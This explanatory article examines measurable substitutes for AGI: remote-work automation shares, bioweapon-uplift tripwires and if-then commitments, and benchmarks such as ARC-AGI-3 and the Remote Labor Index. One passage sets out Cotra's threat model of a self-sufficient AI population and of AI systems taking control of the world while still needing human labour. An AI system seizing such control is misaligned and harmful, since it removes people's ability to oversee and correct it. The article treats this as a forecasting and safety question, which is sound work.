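# Measurable substitutes for AGI: remote-work automation, bioweapon uplift and the automation of ML research

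## Why some researchers replace AGI with specific thresholds

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers to AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Researchers have never agreed on an exact definition, and in 2026 they disagree about whether such a system already exists. Some therefore track capability thresholds instead, which are specific levels of ability that an AI system either has or has not reached. One threshold concerns how much remote work AI can do, where remote work is any work a person can do entirely through a computer and an internet connection. Another is whether AI help would let someone such as a PhD student with laboratory access build a biological weapon. A third is whether AI can do enough machine-learning research to speed up its own development.

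The dispute over the word AGI intensified on September 3, 2026, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing that day with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", as Franzen reported in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026). OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials, according to Business Standard. Astra scored up to 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from ARC Prize, a foundation that tests how well AI systems handle unfamiliar problems. But in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation repeated its earlier warning that a full score would not prove AGI and said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. In October, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said AGI was two to three years away, as Tom's Guide reported in *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*.

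These people did not all mean the same thing by AGI. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) examined Brockman's remarks and a similar announcement by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and found that neither man had given a definition, test or standard of evidence.

### One system, three verdicts

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Astra probably falls short. Business Standard compared the charter's definition with OpenAI's own figures, in which Astra scores 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can carry out multi-step workflows. Neither benchmark represents the whole economy, but a system that outperformed people at most paid work would probably score higher.

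ARC Prize instead defines AGI by its ability to learn, as a system that could acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its ARC-AGI-3 test consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. In one of ARC Prize's two test set-ups, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels. That is human parity or better on this measure of learning, but ARC Prize did not claim more because the games are closed and deterministic, unlike most of the world.

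Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University set a much lower bar. In 2023 they announced that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reports Agüera y Arcas's reasoning that generality and level of ability are separate dimensions, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Astra is plainly AGI in his sense, and so were far weaker models.

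### Naming the milestone

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in 2026 that this kind of split was to be expected because AI's abilities are "jagged", far above the human level on some tasks and far below it on others. A jagged system can satisfy one definition of AGI long before it satisfies the next. If AI had improved evenly, one system might have satisfied all the definitions at roughly the same time, and the choice between them would hardly have mattered. Toner pointed out that serious people had announced AGI in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still put it a decade or more away.

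Benjamin Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* cites a measure of how uneven AI systems' abilities are. In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and more than twenty others listed ten cognitive abilities and scored AI systems on them, with 100% as the human level. GPT-5 scored 57% overall. It came close to people on knowledge, reading, writing and mathematics, but was far below them on speed, memory, and visual and auditory processing. Todd wrote before Astra's release, and newer models have probably closed some of these gaps, though they have not closed all of them. Ethan Mollick reviewed a more recent Anthropic model in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He used a fairly modest definition of AGI (as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer) and still concluded only that the model "almost" met it.

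Toner thinks "AGI" pointed in a clear enough direction when every existing system did one thing, such as reading postcodes or filtering spam. It stopped doing so once systems came within the range of things people mean by it. In her view, people who only mean that AI will get much better can say that, while those who expect the world to change at a certain point should name the milestone that would trigger the change and say why. Her examples are fully automated AI research, because it could lead to an intelligence explosion (a rapid run of AI improving AI), and AI as adaptable as humans, because it could lead to job losses that people never recover from.

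Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who works on forecasting AI risk, had made a similar case in early 2026 in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She did not accept that Claude Opus 4.5, then a leading model, was AGI, saying that it could not, for example, run a vending machine at a profit. But she thought the question was not worth arguing about. Phrases such as "virtually all cognitive tasks" mean different things to different readers, so she preferred to describe the consequence that makes a capability worth forecasting.

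Cotra's example is a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems and the chips, power plants, factories and robots they depend on, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died tomorrow. It would have to repair its own power supply, and eventually mine quartz, make wafers, etch chips and put up buildings to house them. She chose this milestone because of the risk she studies. AI systems that killed everyone before reaching it would soon stop running too. She thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten.

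Self-sufficiency depends on deployment as well as ability. An AI that could run a power grid is not self-sufficient while people still run the grid. Cotra considers this an advantage of the milestone because she expects the AI industry to automate itself within a couple of years of this becoming possible, and the milestone reveals a real disagreement with anyone who doubts that. She also concedes that AI systems could take control of the world while they still needed people for physical work, so it could be too late to start worrying once the milestone is reached.

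Cotra's threshold conveys what is at stake much better than "AGI" does, but it is hard to measure. No laboratory can test it, and Cotra expects a period in which people still do a few jobs in the chain and nobody knows how replaceable they are. The three thresholds on remote work, biological weapons and machine-learning research are less dramatic, but researchers can at least run experiments that bear on them.

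Each threshold matters for a different reason. Todd argues that AI able to do most of the economically important remote tasks, at or below the cost of a skilled person, would earn enormous revenue, which would pay for more AI research. Bioweapon uplift matters because a model that can stand in for an expert adviser would greatly increase the number of people able to make a biological weapon and cause mass casualties. Automated machine-learning research matters because it could make every other capability arrive sooner, and Todd notes that it could come before AI that can do most other jobs. The three need not arrive together or in any particular order.

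### What a threshold has to specify

In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman recalled that in 1950 Alan Turing found machine intelligence too ill-defined to work with and replaced it with a test, in which a person tries to tell a machine's conversation from a human's. A capability threshold replaces AGI in the same way, and it works only if the test is spelled out.

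A primer on AI risk by Holden Karnofsky for the Carnegie Endowment describes an idealized experiment in which determined and reasonably talented people without relevant expertise try to produce and release a particular weapon. They have basic equipment, moderate time and money, public sources such as textbooks, and the AI model. A control group has everything except the model. The threshold is crossed if the group with the model succeeds reasonably often and does better than the control group. Nobody could run the experiment, since success would mean releasing a real weapon, but the description covers everything a threshold needs: the AI system and its tools, the people using it, the task, the comparison without AI, the bar for success, and the time and money allowed. The primer doesn't define "moderate" or "reasonably often", so two careful readers could interpret them very differently.

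The claim that Astra learns an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than a person is a harmless case with published numbers. Filled in from ARC Prize's account, it looks like this:

| Part | ARC-AGI-3 comparison |
|---|---|
| AI system and tools | GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting, with software that preserves its reasoning between moves |
| User | None: the model plays alone |
| Task | Work out the rules and the goal of an unfamiliar game, then win it |
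| Comparison without AI | About 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles |
| Success bar | Fewer actions than the median person who completed the level |
| Time and money | 90-minute sessions at $115 each, plus $5 per completed game, for people; $17,332 for Astra's test run at this setting |

Changing one row of the table can change the verdict. A scaffold, which ARC Prize calls a "harness", is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to act. With the scaffold in the table, or a similar one at a slightly lower reasoning setting, Astra scored between 98% and 99.9%. With ARC Prize's standard scaffold, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down, the same model's best score was 62.7%. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the standard scaffold. TNW's *OpenAI’s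 AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW did this too and gives the proper comparison, 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large increase.

The human median covers only players who finished a level, so Astra had to beat people who succeeded, which is harder than beating everyone who tried. However, Astra would probably have failed a threshold that required AI to match people at equal cost. ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, so the price of Astra's run would have bought more than 1,300 human attempts.

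### Tripwires and if-then commitments

A threshold for a dangerous capability lets developers decide in advance what they will do when a model crosses it. Karnofsky, who helped to develop this approach in 2023, calls this an if-then commitment: if an AI model has capability X, then protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or further development if necessary. If X is the ability to guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, Y would include safeguards that reliably stop users from getting such advice from the model, and security good enough to keep terrorists from stealing the model. Part of the appeal is political, because people who expect the capability next year can sign the same commitment as people who never expect it. The second group believes the commitment will require little more of them than some testing.

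Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, uses "tripwire" for the capability that sets off the commitment, and gives five criteria for choosing one:

- There is a plausible account of how the capability, in wide use and without special protections, would create a danger that society does not already face.
- Reducing the danger could require difficult protections. If cheap ones are enough, a developer should simply adopt them now.
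- The possible damage is very high. Karnofsky looked for a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion.
- The description is precise enough to guide the design of a demanding test.
- The capability might emerge fairly soon.

Karnofsky arrived at six candidates, including help with biological weapons and the automation of AI research. Automation of remote work is not among them, though he pictures the AI systems in question as acting on the world the way a remote worker does, through conversation, code and the internet. The omission makes sense on his criteria, because mass automation might do a great deal of harm to some people but is not an accident or an attack that a developer can prevent by guarding one model better.

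The criterion about testing addresses a weakness that Karnofsky saw in the company policies of 2024. Most evaluations at that time were much easier than the dangerous tasks they stood for. For example, a developer might check whether a model could answer questions about biology. A model that fails can hardly guide someone through the real work, but the developer learns very little from a pass. Such tests are therefore no longer reassuring once models improve enough to pass them.

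Karnofsky therefore proposed that each tripwire come with a limit evaluation, the hardest relevant test that someone could in principle run within a year or so. For weapons, this might mean having a model guide an amateur through an entire safe project that is as difficult as making the weapon. Such tests are slow and expensive, but describing them helps people design cheaper ones. A cheaper test can check for any one skill that a model would need to pass the limit evaluation, and failing it is evidence that the model lacks the dangerous capability. A model that passes the limit evaluation may still be harmless in practice, because controlled conditions differ from the world outside. No practical test could then show that it is harmless, however, so Karnofsky thinks the developer should act as if the model probably has the capability.

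Even a good test can mislead in two ways. A model may fail because the testers used poor prompts or gave it the wrong tools, so they have to work hard at elicitation, which means getting the model's best performance. A model may also pass because it memorised similar problems during training. Since most tests are easier than the dangerous task itself, Karnofsky suggests a buffer, so that protections take effect when tests show that a model is close to a dangerous capability, before anyone can show that the model has it.

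### The second forecast

The philosopher Toby Ord defends vaguer terms in *Broad Timelines* (2026). He compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers can sensibly plan for the stretch inside the cloud, even though they won't be able to name the step at which they entered it. For his own planning, he uses "transformative AI", roughly the point at which AI could take over from humanity if it had the wrong goals, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress.

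A reader objected in the comments that these milestones were just as vague as AGI, and that people would argue for years over whether AI had reached them. Ord agreed that they were vague, but he saw no crisp definition that would serve his purpose. He wants to know how long people have left to do useful work, such as working out how to give AI the right goals. If he instead asked when AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs, he would also need to forecast how that date relates to the deadline he cares about. And he would have to worry about the last 1% of jobs, where employers may insist on a human because of legal responsibility or personal relationships, which have little to do with his question.

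This is the best objection to the whole approach, and the part about the last 1% is right for thresholds so close to 100%. The part about the second forecast applies more widely than Ord allows. Someone who predicts AGI by 2030 and concludes that safety research must be finished by then has also forecast that AGI and the danger will arrive together. Because the term "AGI" is vague, this second forecast goes unstated and nobody checks it. Toner's request that people say why their milestone matters is in effect a request to state it. Ord's own definition avoids the problem by naming the consequences directly, but no test of an AI system can show that the definition has been met.

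A measurable threshold lets people debate separately whether AI has reached it and what would follow. A test can show that a model completes a certain share of remote projects, and economists can then dispute how fast employers will hand those projects over. A laboratory study can show how much a model helps novices, but not how many people would try to build a weapon or what else would stop them. In machine-learning research, it is unclear how the share of the work that AI does translates into faster progress across the field.

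## What a percentage of remote work means

A claim such as "AI can do 40% of remote work" is ambiguous unless it specifies the denominator. Two researchers can agree about what a model can do and still report very different percentages, because one counts tasks and the other counts wages, or because they define remote work differently. "Can do" is also ambiguous, since it may mean that AI helps a worker or replaces one.

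### Which work counts as remote

The best-known estimate comes from *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020), written in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Dingel and Neiman classified almost 1,000 US occupations using O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes what each occupation involves. They ruled out working from home for an occupation if workers' survey answers met any of fifteen conditions, such as spending most of the time walking or running, or handling objects as a very important part of the job. The remaining occupations accounted for 37% of US jobs and, because they tend to pay well, 46% of US wages.

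Dingel and Neiman call the 37% an upper bound. Their method excludes jobs that clearly can't be done at home but still counts many that would be difficult to do there. For example, it classifies 98% of the 8.8 million US teachers as able to work from home, which made sense while schools were teaching online. Reclassifying them would lower the total by about six percentage points.

A researcher at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, needed a denominator for a different purpose, predicting what work AI agents with control of a computer might take over. The researcher had GPT-4o judge whether a person could do each task in O*NET entirely from home with a computer and an internet connection, and checked a small random sample by hand.

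By Epoch's labels, about 34% of tasks are remote, which is close to Dingel and Neiman's 37%, but far fewer jobs are fully remote. Only 13% of occupations had all five of their most important tasks labelled remote, and only 18% had all of their top three. Epoch suggests that the pandemic temporarily lowered people's standards for what they could do adequately from a distance.

Both estimates describe the United States. Dingel and Neiman extended theirs to 85 other countries and found that those with less than a third of US income per head may have only half as many jobs that people can do from home. Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* puts US wages for remotable work at about $7.4 trillion a year. Scaling that by the size of the world economy would give $30 trillion worldwide, but the essay lowers this to about $20 trillion because most countries have less remotable work.

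### Counting tasks, hours, wages or jobs

Once the list of work is settled, the share that AI can do is a weighted sum:

S = Σ wᵢ × aᵢ

Here aᵢ is 1 if AI can do item i and 0 if it cannot, and wᵢ is the item's weight. The weights add up to 1. Much of the disagreement between published percentages comes from the choice of weights.

A hypothetical firm has two remote employees, who each work 40 hours a week. The bookkeeper earns $25 an hour and spends 30 hours entering invoices and 10 reconciling accounts. The lawyer earns $100 an hour and spends 10 hours drafting contracts and 30 negotiating them. AI can do all of this work except the negotiating.

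| Unit | AI's part | S |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| Hours | 50 of 80 | 62.5% |
| Whole jobs | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| Wages | $2,000 of $5,000 a week | 40% |

The AI is the same in every row. Measuring by wages gives the lowest figure here because the one task AI cannot do is highly paid. If AI could do all of the lawyer's work and none of the bookkeeper's, the same measure would give the highest figure, 80%.

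A given percentage is usually much harder to reach when it counts whole jobs rather than tasks, because an AI that can't do one of a job's tasks can't do the whole job. Suppose each job consists of ten tasks, and an AI has a 90% chance of being able to do each task, independently of the others. It could then do all ten tasks in only about 35% of jobs (0.9¹⁰). To do 90% of jobs, it would need to be able to do about 99% of tasks.

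Independence is a pessimistic assumption, since the tasks in one job tend to resemble each other. If AI's abilities clustered perfectly, so that it could do either all of a job's tasks or none of them, an AI that could do 90% of tasks could do 90% of jobs. Remoteness, at least, clusters strongly in Epoch's labels. If remote tasks were scattered at random, the first five tasks listed would all be remote in about 0.5% of occupations, but the actual figure is 13%. The share of ten-task jobs that AI could do in full is probably well inside the range from 35% to 90%.

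### Exposed, automatable, profitable, automated

Many of the percentages people cite measure exposure, which is weaker than automation. A task is exposed if AI could help with it substantially. It is automatable if AI could do it in place of a person to an acceptable standard. It is profitable to automate if that would also cost the employer less, and it is automated only when AI actually does it.

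The most cited exposure scores come from Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI, who in 2023 counted a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality. They estimated that 80% of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed and that 19% had at least half. A worker who finishes in half the time is still doing the task, so these figures do not measure how many workers an employer could do without. Lund, Euyang and colleagues found in *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) that policy analysts still use the 2023 scores, often without the cautions that came with them.

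The scores also depend on who does the rating. Lund and colleagues describe a 2026 replication by Yin and colleagues, who applied the original rubric with three newer models and found that average exposure differed between them by a factor of 3.6. The models disagreed most about supervisory jobs and jobs that mix mental and physical work. Three models agreed more closely under a different rubric in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), which screens out physically infeasible tasks. Their average scores ranged from 29.2 to 33.6 out of 100, though models that agree can all be wrong.

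Partial credit makes an even larger difference. Eloundou and colleagues gave a task full credit if a general-purpose AI system could halve the time it takes on its own, and half credit if the speed-up would need extra software, integration with a company's systems or the ability to process images. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) keeps the original task labels, varies only the partial credit, and counts the US workers in occupations that score above 0.5. The count is 5.5 million with no partial credit, 36.2 million with half credit and 74.1 million with full credit. Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle how much credit to give software that nobody has built yet, and that anyone who publishes an exposure figure should therefore report it under several levels of partial credit.

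The same caution applies to a widely quoted figure from researchers at MIT and other institutions. In *The Iceberg Index*, Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) estimated that AI could perform skills worth 11.7% of US wages, or about $1.2 trillion a year. They catalogued more than 13,000 AI tools and counted a skill as automatable if a language model could use an existing tool for the relevant tasks. They also assumed that a skill demonstrated in one occupation carries over to others, which they acknowledge makes the result an upper bound in that respect. But they counted only tools already in production, so the index may miss what the newest models can do. They say the index measures exposure and does not predict job losses or the pace of adoption.

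The paper contrasts the 11.7% with 2.2% for "visible" adoption. Both figures estimate exposure, but the 2.2% covers only computing and technology occupations, where people already use AI heavily. It doesn't measure how much work AI has taken over.

The 11.7% ($1.2 trillion) is a share of all US wages, including those of builders and cooks. If every exposed skill belonged to remotable work, the exposed share of that work would be about 16%, using Epoch's figure of $7.4 trillion.

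Automation needs a stricter standard. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) counts a task only if technology could do a substantial part of its core well and cheaply enough for typical employers to cut the labour they use on it. Assistance that leaves the amount of labour unchanged does not count. Automating a task must therefore be profitable as well as technically possible, and much of the work that technology could do may not be profitable to automate. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) examined tasks exposed to computer vision, AI that interprets images, and found that the tasks worth automating for an individual firm accounted for only about 11% of the pay for all the exposed tasks. According to the paper, that share would rise substantially if suppliers could spread the cost of a system across the whole economy, and would probably be considerably larger with language models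 included. The 11% is not comparable to the Iceberg Index's 11.7%, which is the share of all pay that goes to exposed tasks.

Surveys are the main evidence of what AI has already taken over. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that in more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. At least half of workers use it in only 40% of occupations, and for less than 3% of job tasks. Using AI may mean just asking it a question. Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI* looks for delegation in a July 2026 survey of 1,106 employed US adults. It finds that AI is replacing people on some tasks, but notes that this does not necessarily mean it is replacing the workers.

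One reason is that employers can rearrange jobs. Lund and colleagues cite a model by Demirer and others in which AI takes over a series of consecutive steps and firms bundle the remaining steps into new jobs. Whether AI can replace a worker then depends partly on the order of their tasks, which a list of tasks does not show.

### Cut-offs from 10% to 99%

Several people have proposed a percentage at which remote-work automation would count as a milestone. In *AI Timelines*, Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil (2023) debated when AI would be "able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs", and their median answers ranged from 4 to 40 years. "Fully remote" excludes jobs with a physical part, and "current" limits the count to jobs that existed in 2023. As a comment on *AI Timelines* pointed out, "able to replace" requires only that the jobs could be automated, so the threshold can be crossed before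 anyone is laid off.

It leaves some doubt about whether the unit is jobs or tasks. In the comments, one of the forecasters restated the prediction as 99% of remotable *tasks*, which would include the paperwork of a nurse, whose job is not fully remote. That is also an easier target than 99% of jobs. In the ten-task example, an AI that can do 99% of tasks can do only about 90% of jobs, and it would need to do 99.9% of tasks to do 99% of jobs.

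A looser definition of AGI requires AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The lower percentage makes this threshold easier to reach, but "knowledge work" is harder to define than "remote work". For example, plumbers need a great deal of knowledge but also do physical work. Psychiatry requires no physical strength, but some patients will want a person in the room.

A "drop-in remote worker" is an AI system that an employer could take on much as it would a human contractor, with similar oversight and background information. It may need a lot of help to set up, but then it works on its own. A chatbot that did every task well but needed a person to hand it the next one would score highly on a list of tasks but would not qualify as a drop-in worker. An informal version set the threshold at half of remote workers, with the remark that even 10% would change a great deal.

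METR's *AGI*, a briefing by a research nonprofit that tests AI systems, reserves the term AGI for systems that could take over "the vast majority of non-physical work" and do it as well as an expert would, even on complicated projects lasting months. An AI therefore can't qualify by doing only short, easy tasks well. But the briefing gives no percentage for "vast majority", so people could disagree about when AI has met the definition.

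### Why the job list needs a date

A percentage of remote work needs a date, because the jobs on offer change as AI improves. Suppose AI can do 50 out of 100 kinds of remote job. If clients stop hiring people for those 50, a new survey of the jobs on offer will find only the other 50. AI's score will then fall from 50% to zero, even though it can do as much as before. Something like this may already be happening on freelance marketplaces, because many clients now try a chatbot before they post a job.

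The list also changes for reasons unrelated to AI. *Remote Work Across Jobs, Companies and Space* (Hansen, Lambert and colleagues) analysed nearly 600 million job postings in five English-speaking countries and found a lasting shift to remote work after the pandemic, so a job that was not remote in 2019 may be remote now. Lund and colleagues count twelve quarterly updates to O*NET since 2023, in which its maintainers added, dropped and re-rated tasks.

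Freezing the list at 2023 makes scores from different years comparable, but an AI that can do 99% of the remote jobs of 2023 may still be unable to do many of the jobs people hold in 2030. A score on the frozen list therefore measures AI progress since 2023, and a forecast of unemployment would also need an up-to-date list.

### The last few percent

A cut-off of 99% can be a very different test of ability from one of 90%. A commenter on the 2023 discussion gave the example of a software project that would take a reasonably skilled person a week. Such projects may make up less than 1% of remote jobs, but jobs that demand at least that much cognitive ability make up more than 1%, so AI could not reach 99% without being able to handle them. AI might reach a cut-off of 10% or 50% through routine work alone.

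The last few percent can also decide how much output rises. Suppose AI does a share S of the hours instantly and for free, and people do the rest at their usual speed. Each person can then produce 1 / (1 − S) times as much as before. That is 10 times as much at 90% and 100 times at 99%, so going from 90% to 99% adds more output than going from zero to 90%. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* gives a small example of the work left for people. An AI agent moved part of an article from Google Docs to the publishing platform Substack but handled the footnotes badly, so a person still had to finish the job.

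None of this applies if the last 1% is jobs that employers reserve for people, as Ord suggested, and no other work has to wait for those jobs. AI could then transform the economy without ever reaching 99%. A missed threshold is much more informative when researchers also report which jobs are left and why.

### What automating remote work would do to output

Epoch AI's estimate of the effect on the economy starts from a standard production function, a formula that relates the amount of work put in to the amount of output:

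Y = A[αR^ρ + (1 − α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, R and N are the numbers of remote and non-remote workers, α is the weight of remote work, and A is technology. The parameter ρ sets the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1 / (1 − ρ), which measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other. When σ is below 1, the two kinds of work depend on each other, and adding remote workers soon adds little to output. When σ is above 1, remote work can increasingly replace non-remote work.

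Epoch assumes that 34% of work is remote at the start and that AI then multiplies the number of remote workers by 100 to 1,000, which would mean tens of billions of digital workers in data centres. It also assumes that half of the people displaced move to non-remote work. US output roughly doubles in the pessimistic case (σ = 0.5) and grows more than tenfold in the optimistic case (σ = 10). Over a decade, that would mean annual growth of more than 7% and more than 25%, respectively.

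If R, N and Y all equal 1 today and σ is 0.5, output can never exceed N / (1 − α), however many digital workers there are. The displaced people who change jobs raise N to about 1.26, and dividing by 0.66 gives the pessimistic figure of 1.9. If none of them found non-remote work, the ceiling would be 1.5. The ceiling also depends on the choice of denominator, and rises to about 2.4 if Dingel and Neiman's 37% of jobs and 46% of wages replace the 34% and the same share of displaced workers change jobs as in the first case.

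Epoch's researcher considers the optimistic case more likely, mainly because of the pandemic. About a third of US workers switched to remote work, but output fell by only about 9% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, and part of that fall was due to people leaving the labour force. Studies of a rough stand-in, the elasticity of substitution between skilled and unskilled labour, suggest a value of about 4 after correction for publication bias. The value of 0.5 comes from estimates for food and other goods, which are very poor substitutes for each other.

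The pandemic evidence is weaker than it looks, because most of those workers carried on with much the same tasks in a different place. That does not show that extra remote work can make up for a shortage of builders or nurses. Epoch's researcher acknowledges that many of the tasks may have been possible to do remotely all along, but argues that in that case AI could replace more of the economy's work, so the effect would still be large. In CEPR's *How many jobs can be done at home?*, Dingel and Neiman themselves warned that there are probably important complementarities between jobs that people can do at home and jobs they cannot, which suggests a lower elasticity of substitution.

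The effect can still be very large at elasticities well below 10. If the number of remote workers rises a hundredfold and Epoch's other assumptions stay the same, the formula gives about 26 times today's output at an elasticity of 4, and between five and six times at an elasticity of 1.

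## How AI is tested on remote work

Any estimate of how automation would affect output has to assume how much remote work AI can do. Several groups have tried to measure this directly by giving AI systems real or realistic assignments and comparing the results with professionals' work. Their results vary widely. In autumn 2025, the best model nearly matched professionals on a set of office tasks from OpenAI, while the best AI agent completed 2.5% of the projects in a sample of freelance work.

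### How the Remote Labor Index works

The freelance sample is the Remote Labor Index (RLI), a set of projects that professionals have already completed. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI released it in October 2025 (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). They began with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, and dropped those that did not suit a standardised test. They advertised a job in each remaining category and recruited 358 freelancers, who had averaged more than 2,300 hours of work through Upwork. The freelancers sold them 550 examples of past work for an average of $41 each. The researchers also commissioned a few projects and got permission to use others they found online. After several rounds of review, they kept 240 projects in 23 categories.

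Each project has a written brief, a folder of input files and the professional's finished work. One project is a set of five short 3D animations advertising a pair of earbuds, based on a handful of images. Another is a browser game in which players merge falling objects. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are much higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects were very large.

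The AI agent receives the brief and the input files, but not the professional's work. It also gets a list of the file formats that the judges can open, and an instruction not to ask any questions. When it has finished, human judges compare its work with the professional's and give it one of three ratings:

- **1:** The AI's work does not satisfy the brief as well as the professional's, or is so much worse that a reasonable client would not accept it.
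- **2:** The AI's work satisfies the brief as well as the professional's, and a reasonable client would accept it.
- **3:** A reasonable client would accept the AI's work, and it is better overall than the professional's.

Three judges rate the work independently and the majority decides. The automation rate is the percentage of projects rated 2 or 3. Mazeika and colleagues first tried a detailed checklist for each project, but found that work could satisfy the checklist and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design.

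Every project counts equally toward the completion rate, whatever its price. Manus, the most successful agent at launch, completed 2.5% of the projects, but these were worth only $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or about 1.2%. The researchers also calculate "autoflation", which is how much less the whole set of projects would cost a buyer who used AI wherever it succeeded for less than the professional charged.

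At launch, the judges agreed with each other 94.4% of the time. High agreement was easy to reach because nearly all the AI work failed, and two judges who rejected everything without looking would have agreed every time. The researchers then re-examined every success. They also checked 50 projects at random for work that the judges had wrongly rejected, and found none. But a sample of 50 can't rule out a wrongful rejection rate of up to 5.8% (at 95% confidence), which is more than twice Manus's score of 2.5%. Manus's true success rate at launch may therefore have been somewhat higher than its score.

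The judges also know which work is the AI's, because they always see the professional's version as the reference. A judge who dislikes AI work could mark it down, although judges are trained to overlook minor flaws that the professional's work shares. Outsiders can't check most of the verdicts, because the researchers keep 230 of the projects private to stop them from leaking into AI training data. Epoch AI's review page, *Remote Labor Index*, labels the benchmark "Not enough info".

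The professionals' results are all successes because the researchers dropped any project whose human version a reasonable client would have refused. Freelancers sometimes misread a brief or do poor work. If a second professional redid all 240 projects, judges would probably prefer some of the originals, so even a very good freelancer might score well below 100%.

### What the sample leaves out

The RLI covers only work that one person can do alone and deliver all at once. Mazeika and colleagues excluded tutoring, customer service, recruiting and project management because they depend on dealing with other people, and long-term contractor roles because they have no single end product. They excluded search-engine optimisation because its results can't be judged immediately, and legal work because most of it contains too much personal information. They also excluded mobile and desktop apps,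 which don't run on the website where the judges view the results.

Content writing, by contrast, is missing because AI could already do many of the projects. Leaving it out makes the automation rate lower than it would be for freelance work as a whole. Leaving out work that involves other people probably makes the rate higher, since the agent never has to find out what a client really wants. It is unclear which effect is larger.

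The sample is also heavy on visual work such as video, 3D modelling, graphic design and architecture. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this mix is closer to the freelance market than earlier benchmarks, which concentrated on software, research and writing. However, they based this comparison on the categories listed on Upwork, not the number of jobs in each, and they acknowledge that the jobs are more skewed towards software. AI agents are good at software, so they would probably score higher on a sample that matched the number of jobs in each category.

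Freelance projects are only one kind of remote work. An employee builds up knowledge of an organisation over years and often works out what to do without a brief. An automation rate of 15.8% on the RLI therefore doesn't mean that AI can do 15.8% of remote work, whether measured in tasks, hours, wages or jobs. Mazeika and colleagues note that an AI with a perfect score might still be worse than people at the work the index leaves out.

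### From 2.5% to 15.8%

By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had raised the best score to 15.8%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports higher scores for Fable 5 and two other new models than for any earlier system. The number of projects and the 95% intervals in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects completed | 95% interval |
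|---|---|---|---|
| Manus (at launch) | 2.5% | 6 | 1–5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 | 2–8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 | 4–10% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 | 5–13% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | 11–21% |

The intervals are wide because 240 projects is a small sample. Fable 5's score of 15.8% has a standard error of √(0.158 × 0.842 / 240), or about 2.4 percentage points, so two standard errors on either side give a range of roughly 11% to 21%. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 differ by only five projects, which could easily be chance. Fable 5 completed 18 more projects than Opus 4.8, which is unlikely to be chance. These calculations treat the 240 projects as a random sample of similar freelance work, and do not apply to the kinds of work that the RLI leaves out.

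Some news reports give Fable 5's score as 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the researchers had evaluated only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. That score corresponds to 35 successes out of 218. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, its score would have been 14.6%. The later figure of 15.8% matches 38 successes out of 240, so the researchers probably finished the evaluation and found three more successes.

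Newer models do not always score higher. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.25%, less than the older Grok 4. But Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since Fable 5, so the best systems of late 2026 can probably complete more than 15.8% of the projects.

### What changed besides the models

The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% overstates how much the models improved, because the researchers also worked much harder to get the best performance out of them. At launch, an attempt cost $2.34 on average and never more than $30, and agents that operated a desktop computer had a default limit of one hour. For the 2026 results, each agent had up to 24 hours per project, a powerful graphics chip if needed, and a computer with more than 30 professional applications. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, because Anthropic charges more for it.

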